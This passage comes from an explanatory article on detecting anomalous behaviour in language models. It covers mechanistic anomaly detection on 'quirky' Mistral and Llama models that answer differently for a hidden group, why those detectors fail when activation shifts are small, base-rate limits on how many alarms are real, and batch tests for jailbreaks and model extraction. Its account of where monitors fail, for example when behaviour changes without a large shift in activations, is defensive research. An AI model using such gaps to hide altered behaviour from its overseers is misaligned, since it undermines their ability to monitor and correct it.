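|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.815 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.666 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.568 | 0.673 | 0.908 |
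| Average over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.796 | 0.805 |

The middle column measures distance only along the leading principal directions, like Hotelling's T². Reconstruction error measures the remaining directions, which evidently held much of the signal on the hemisphere task. On the sentence task, including them in the distance made the result worse. EleutherAI didn't test the remaining directions by themselves, so we can't tell from this comparison how well reconstruction error would have done.

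The last column, the "mechanistic" part, estimates how much the model's answer would change if each attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer's attention step) produced its average output. This worked much better on the sentence task, but neither it nor any variant consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

The activation detector did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.866) as when they would disagree (0.856), so it wasn't simply detecting wrong answers. It may have detected a different way of answering, or only that the model had identified the name as belonging to Bob's group.

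All the methods also did poorly on science questions and on judging the sentiment of a text. A flaw in the science questions made them very hard for any anomaly detector. The answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones, so Alice's own hard questions looked unusual too.

#### Failure on a second model

The results were worse on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model from 2024. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report an average AUROC of 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on Llama, compared with 0.816 on Mistral. The Mistral figure is lower than EleutherAI's earlier 0.871 for the same type of detector. They conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

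Detection remained easy on arithmetic, but on questions about city populations, the best AUROC of any detector fell from 0.987 with Mistral to 0.581 with Llama. On some other tasks, there was little to detect because Llama had never properly learned to imitate Bob. Llama did answer the population questions differently for Bob, so that doesn't explain the drop there.

More elaborate descriptions of normal activations didn't help. A detector that counted active sparse-autoencoder entries that never appeared in the trusted data averaged 0.737 on Llama. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers.

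EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that one ratio predicted much of the success or failure:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance.

The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' average activations. Johnston and colleagues found no good detectors where S was below 0.01 and few bad ones where it was above 0.1. Reconstruction error would probably also work poorly when S is low. In the earlier example of a broad corpus with k = 512, shrinking the unfamiliar component from 5% to 1% of the usual squared length would leave the error only 0.7 standard deviations above average.

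EleutherAI called the results discouraging and put the work aside. A model's behaviour can change in important ways without its activations moving far enough for these detectors to flag them.

### How many alarms would be real?

Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce almost nothing but false alarms if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of prompts that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

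pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 95% of attacks. Among a million prompts, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks. The number of false alarms depends on f.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 149,985 | 0.06% |
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
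| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

LCF's false-alarm rates in the backdoor tests put it near the top row. A monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) comes close to the third row. It flagged 1% of harmless inputs and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but at this attack rate fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A detector calibrated on 200 texts can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the last two rows.

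Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. If attack and non-attack scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only about 58% at a 0.1% rate. At that lower rate, about 5% of its alarms would be real, rather than the 9% in the table.

An alarm can still be useful if false alarms do little harm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a flagged prompt is 19 times as likely to be an attack as a random one. The operator could send flagged prompts to a slower second check. If that check also catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, about 90 attacks and 500 harmless prompts remain, so around 15% of the final alarms are real. Blocking every flagged prompt after the first check would instead turn away 50,000 harmless prompts.

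### Testing a whole batch

Attackers often send many prompts, so another option is to test prompts in batches. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) tests whether the hidden states from a batch of incoming prompts could plausibly come from the same distribution as those from an attack-free reference.

On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. It also identifies which features of the activations changed, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. The jailbreaks formed two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one with elaborate scaffolding around the request and one with direct requests. A detector that uses only one direction could miss one of the groups.

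*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses a simpler comparison to look for people trying to copy a model by querying it repeatedly. It turns each query into a vector with a separate encoder and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

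The result is zero if all three averages are 0.8, and rises to 0.6 if the average similarity between the batches drops to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.8. The detector's threshold is set on batches of ordinary queries, and its false-alarm rate is measured on other ordinary queries not used to choose the threshold.

Pooling scores across prompts helps because random variation averages out. Suppose attack prompts score one standard deviation higher than ordinary prompts on average. The AUROC for single prompts is then only 0.76. But the average of 100 ordinary scores has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score, so the average of 100 attack scores would typically be ten of these smaller standard deviations above the ordinary mean.

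Ordinary traffic dilutes this advantage. If a share q of n independent prompts are attacks, the batch average rises by q√n times its standard deviation. With 10% attacks, that is one standard deviation for a batch of 100 and ten for a batch of 10,000. With one attack in 10,000, reaching three standard deviations would take a batch of 900 million prompts. A test that looks at more than the average might need fewer, but this kind of monitoring is better suited to sustained campaigns than to isolated attacks. Grouping prompts by account would keep one attacker's prompts from being diluted by everyone else's.

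In EleutherAI's experiments, detection also worked better on collections of prompts than on single prompts. The best detector for Mistral looked for directions in which the test prompts varied more than the trusted ones, and raised the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.936. Bob always used the same rule on a given task, so each collection contained many examples of one kind of anomaly. Collections might help much less if every anomaly were different.

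A batch test can detect a change even when every prompt is familiar, unlike reconstruction error on single prompts. If half of a bank's usual questions concern transfers and half concern balances, a batch of only transfer questions is unusual even though each question is ordinary. The cause could be an attack or something harmless, such as payday. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) points out that tests for any difference raise false alarms over such harmless changes. It proposes giving each input an outlier score and testing whether the new batch contains substantially more outliers than the reference.

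Reconstruction error could supply those outlier scores. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 independent familiar prompts should produce about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7. A batch with 80 flags would be more than four standard deviations above that average and worth investigating, even though most of the flagged prompts would probably be harmless. The payday batch would not raise an alarm if the basis reconstructs transfer questions as well as it does the usual mix.
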